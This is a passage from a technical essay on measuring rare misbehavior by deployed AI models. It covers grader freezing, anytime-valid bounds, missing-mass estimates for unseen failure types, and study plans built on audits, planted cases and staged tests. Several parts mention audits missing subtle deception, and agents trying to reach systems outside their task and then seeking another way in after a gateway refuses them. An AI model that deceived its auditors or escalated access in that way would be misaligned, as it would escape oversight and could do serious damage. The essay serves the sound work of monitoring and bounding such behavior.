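where y is the label (1 or 0) and q the chance that a single draw picks that session. If the classifier gives a true event a very low score, q is tiny and that event can dominate the estimate. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) warns about these extreme weights and reduces the problem by dividing the traffic into strata first. Drawing part of the sample at random from all use also limits them. If that part is half the sample, no session can have a weight above 2.

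### Freezing the grader and the forecast

Freezing a grader means fixing the model version, its instructions, its threshold and the guidance for human reviewers. In an explanation quoted by Social Media Today, Meta attributed a rise in several kinds of violating content on its platforms, including nudity and graphic violence, largely to better reviewer training and new review procedures. These changed how people labeled the samples, so a reader can't tell from such figures whether the content itself became more common.

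The developer can detect this kind of drift by keeping a few thousand old transcripts and grading them again at the end of the study. Any change in their flag rate comes from the grader.

The registered forecast should include the count and the number of test runs behind it. A second person should recompute every registered number from the raw data, since one mistyped old rate was enough to change the sign of OpenAI's overall result.

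### The window and the score

OpenAI's window ran from day 7 to day 21 after release, which for GPT-5.4 meant 12 to 26 March 2026. Skipping the first week leaves out people who are only trying the new model, and two full weeks include each day of the week twice. A claim about the following year needs several windows. Because the developer may change the model's standing instructions during a window, it helps to publish the rate for each week and the date of every change.

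Williams and colleagues chose the binomial log-likelihood for their formal tests, and a few common categories dominated that score. They say they care more about multiplicative errors but found them awkward to test. Under the binomial log-likelihood, forecasting half the true rate is penalized 100 times as much for a behavior that occurs 1 time in 10,000 as for one that occurs 1 time in a million.

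Before release, a designer can test whether a total score is sensitive to rare behaviors by halving the forecasts for the five rarest behaviors in the previous model's data and recomputing the total. If the total barely changes, the score is unsuitable for a study of rare behaviors. The designer could instead judge each behavior separately against the tolerance and register in advance how many must fall within it.

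The log-likelihood loss also becomes infinite if an event occurs after a forecast of exactly zero. OpenAI's half-event correction avoids this by treating zero events as half an event, so finding none in 200,000 replays gives a forecast of 1 in 400,000.

### Looking at the data early

Ordinary bounds assume a single look at a sample whose size was fixed in advance, but a developer who monitors a new model for safety will look at the counts every day. Suppose the limit is 1 event in 10,000 sessions and the developer stops as soon as the ordinary 95% upper bound falls below it. The developer would then stop at 30,000 sessions with no events, 47,000 with one, 63,000 with two, and so on.

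If the true rate is exactly at the limit, each of these looks gives the system another chance to pass by luck. The probability that it has passed is 5% after the first look and about 13% by 105,000 sessions, and it approaches 100% if the looks continue indefinitely.

An *anytime-valid bound* stays correct however often people inspect the data and whenever they stop. One way to build it is to imagine a gambler who bets that the rate is below the limit p. The gambler starts with a stake of 1, which grows by a factor of 1 + 0.75p with each clean session and falls to a quarter with each event. If the true rate is p or higher, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. So the developer can stop whenever it reaches 20. Solving for p gives the bound after k events in N sessions:

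(ln 20 + k · ln 4)/(0.75N) ≈ (4.0 + 1.85k)/N

| Events seen | Ordinary 95% bound, one look | Anytime-valid 95% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/N | 4.0/N |
| 1 | 4.7/N | 5.8/N |
| 2 | 6.3/N | 7.7/N |
| 5 | 10.5/N | 13.2/N |

This approach needs about a third more data when there are no events. With a limit of 1 in 10,000, a system whose true rate is a quarter of the limit passes after about 74,000 sessions on average. A system whose true rate is above 54% of the limit may never pass, because the stake tends to shrink.

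Reversing the bet can refute a claim early. The stake doubles with each event and shrinks slightly with each clean session. If the claim implies one expected event so far, six events are enough to refute it.

Anytime-valid bounds differ a great deal at low rates. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple one that divides the permitted 5% error among all possible looks at the data, with the nth look getting a share proportional to 1/n². Its width doesn't depend on how rare the events are, so after a million clean sessions its upper limit is still 4 in 1,000, compared with 4 in a million for the gambler's bound.

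### Failure types that nobody listed

All of these steps concern a misbehavior that someone has already defined. The *missing mass* is the probability that the next session shows a type of failure not yet seen. The *Good–Turing estimate* of it is simple:

missing mass ≈ (number of types seen exactly once)/N

If reviewers read 10,000 sessions and find 12 types of failure, three of them only once, the estimated chance that the next session shows a new type of failure is 3 in 10,000. That is the share of sessions whose failure would have been new to a reviewer who had read all the others.

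If every type has occurred at least twice, the estimate is zero, which is not a bound. Testers also want to stop when the estimate is low enough, which brings back the problem of repeated looks. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) solves both problems with a bet like the one above. The stake grows with each session that shows no new type and shrinks when one appears. Because new types are common early in testing, the method averages over bets that start at different times, so early losses don't ruin all of them. The method works because the missing mass can only fall as reviewers see more types, so a limit on its past value also holds later.

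The method was tested on 4,961 sessions of real coding agents from a public collection, in 1,000 simulated studies that drew repeatedly from those sessions. A language model had identified the failures, and an automatic procedure had grouped them into 538 types. On average, the simulated studies needed 3,045 sessions to show, at 95% confidence, that the missing mass was below 10%.

| Labeling method, target 10% | Sessions | Reference labels |
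|---|---|---|
| Reference label for every session | 3,045 | 3,045 |
| Cheaper model on every session, corrected by random audits | 8,943 | 896 |
| Cheaper model, with reference labels where it is unsure | 6,291 | 3,297 |

The cheaper model agreed with the reference labels 82% of the time. Random audits needed 70% fewer reference labels but almost three times as many sessions, and the last method saved no labels. The reference labels also came from a language model, so the experiment tests the statistics better than it tests the labeling.

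A missing mass of 10% is still very high for a safety claim. By the same formula, a limit of 1 in a million would take about 4.6 million sessions, even if none contained a failure. The missing mass also depends on how finely failures are divided into types, since narrower types make more failures count as new. Li and colleagues suggest counting a failure as new only if the existing fixes would not have prevented it, which ties the definition to whether the developer needs another fix.

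### OpenAI's threshold for new types

OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new type of misaligned behavior at a rate of about 0.003% or higher. This limit applied to each type separately. The researchers assumed that the audit would find any type that appeared at least ten times in the sample.

To calculate the threshold, they allowed a 5% chance of missing anything and divided it among at most ten new types, which leaves 0.5% for each. A type with an expected count of 20 has a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. Twenty events in 700,000 conversations is a rate of 2.9 per 100,000.

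The threshold depends little on the assumed number of types. It would be 2.2 in 100,000 with one type and 3.4 in 100,000 with a hundred. It depends much more on the assumption that the audit never misses a type with ten occurrences. The table gives the lowest rate at which the audit would still find a type 99.5% of the time if it instead noticed each occurrence with some fixed probability, independently of the others.

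| Chance of noticing one occurrence | One noticed case is enough | Three noticed cases are needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.8 in 100,000 | 1.3 in 100,000 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| 25% | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| 10% | 7.6 | 13 |
| 1% | 76 | 132 |

OpenAI's figure therefore holds if the audit notices at least 27% of occurrences and a single case is enough to recognize a new type. If people need three cases to recognize it, the audit has to notice at least 46%. Both thresholds assume that the audit notices each occurrence independently of the others. This is optimistic, because an audit that doesn't recognize a subtle kind of deception will probably miss it all ten times.

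The only evidence on recall is the calculator hacking case. A developer could test recall by inventing new types of misbehavior, planting ten examples of each in the sample and having people who don't know about them run the audit. If they found all the planted types, the lower limit on recall would be 86% with 20 types and 95% with 59.

The threshold applies to each type separately, so ten new types just below it could together affect 2.9 in 10,000 conversations. The method of Li and colleagues would directly set an upper bound on that total.

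### Three complete plans

All three plans assume a service with a million sessions a day and a grader that catches 90% of events and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean sessions.

| | 1 in 10,000, within a factor of 2 | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field sessions | 500,000 at random from two weeks | All 14 million from two weeks | All 45 million from 45 days |
| Planted cases or staged tests | 200 planted | 400 planted | 900 staged |
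| Transcripts people read | About 725 | About 1,700 | About 1,350 |
| Supports the claim | 36 to 63 verified events | 4 or fewer | No escalation in any staged test |
| Refutes the claim | 8 or fewer, or 117 or more | 20 or more | One catastrophe |

For the first claim, the study would find about 45 verified events if the forecast is correct. The ranges assume a design effect of 2. The developer should estimate this value from earlier traffic and recalculate it afterwards. Reviewers read 45 true flags, about 500 false ones and the 180 planted cases that the grader caught, without knowing which are planted. If the forecast is exactly right, the study confirms it about 80% of the time. A count such as 80 is inconclusive, and the developer should report it that way.

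Checking the second claim requires every session in the window. The grader will raise about 14,000 false alarms, so a second grader screens its flags before people read them. If the second grader repeats a tenth of the mistakes, people read about 1,400 false alarms, along with 324 planted cases. The two graders together catch 81% of the planted cases, and the calculation uses the lower limit of that estimate, 77%. If the true rate is 1 in 4 million, the claim has an 84% chance of passing.

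If the study finds 5 to 19 events, the result is undecided, and the developer can keep counting only if it registered an anytime-valid bound at the start. That bound would lower the number of events permitted in the first 14 million sessions from four to three. The thresholds assume that each event comes from a different user.

Direct counting can't check the third claim, since 45 million clean sessions only show a rate below 1 in 15 million. The field study therefore has to count a precursor. Suppose agents try to reach a system outside their task in 1 of every 100,000 sessions, and every attempt goes through a logged gateway. In 45 days the log will contain about 450 attempts. An attempt leads to a catastrophe only if the agent looks for another way in after the gateway refuses it, and then uses that access to do serious damage.

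Testers stage 450 situations for each of these two steps, and the system never takes either step. Setting each of the three limits at 98.3% confidence, so that all of them hold together at 95%, gives

(1.1 in 100,000) × (1 in 110) × (1 in 110) ≈ 1 in 1.1 billion

A single escalation in either set would weaken this to about 1 in 750 million, and the claim would fail.

The 450 situations also have to differ from one another. With only 45 precursors continued ten times each, the bound would be 1 in 12 million, which is worse than the bound from the clean sessions alone. For the last step, testers have to write the preceding step into the transcript themselves because the system never took it, and the model may react differently to an action it didn't choose.

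The bound therefore depends on two assumptions, that the staged tests resemble the field and that no catastrophe can happen without the precursor. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) studies similar certificates for agents that attempt multi-step tasks. It warns that these certificates rest on assumptions that audits don't test, and that changing those assumptions can substantially change the certified figure. The developer should publish the probability it gives to each assumption next to the 1 in 1.1 billion figure.

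### Who can run such a study

Only the developer has the logs needed to check all use of the model. An outsider can replay public conversations, as Sheahan and Carroll did with about 100,000 from WildChat. With a sample that size, a behavior must occur in about 3 of every 100,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. The replay gives a second laboratory estimate, which must still be checked against field data. A company that builds the model into its product can run the first plan on its own traffic, but the result applies only to its users.

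An independent group could still set a study's terms by registering the forecast, the grader's instructions and the decision rule. The developer could then run the grader on its logs and return only counts. This keeps conversations private, although the group has to trust the developer's sampling.

An auditor with access to the logs could check the sampling as well. Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022) describes the controls over how the company calculates its published figures on violating content, and an outside auditor assessed those controls. The report covers one quarter and the policies in force at the time. AI developers would need such assessments more often because their models change every few months.

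For anyone else to judge a field check, the developer has to publish four things.

| What to publish | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Exposure: sessions, turns or agent-hours in the window, for each product | Nobody can turn counts into rates |
| Sampling rule: exclusions, and the chance of selection in each stratum | Nobody can weight the sample back to all use |
| Grader errors: sensitivity, false alarms, and the number and kind of planted cases | A low rate may only mean that the grader missed most events |
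| Counts: flags, verified events and distinct users, and the events behind the forecast | Nobody can calculate an interval or a design effect |

One precedent is GPT-5.4's system card, in which OpenAI included estimates from production-like traffic as a pilot. Another is Meta's reporting, which gives a 95% range for the share of views that go to violating content, such as 18 to 20 in 10,000, and only an upper limit for very rare violations. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) adds that about 91% of enforcement actions on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct. These figures help in judging wrongful removals but don't measure the violations that Meta missed.

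*SIEVE* (2025) proposes a more complete format for checking collections of computer code. Each collection has a machine-readable record of the number of items checked, the violations found and an anytime-valid interval. Anyone can repeat the calculation because the random draw and the checking program are fixed. A developer could publish the same record for a field check, but only an auditor with access to the logs could repeat the check.
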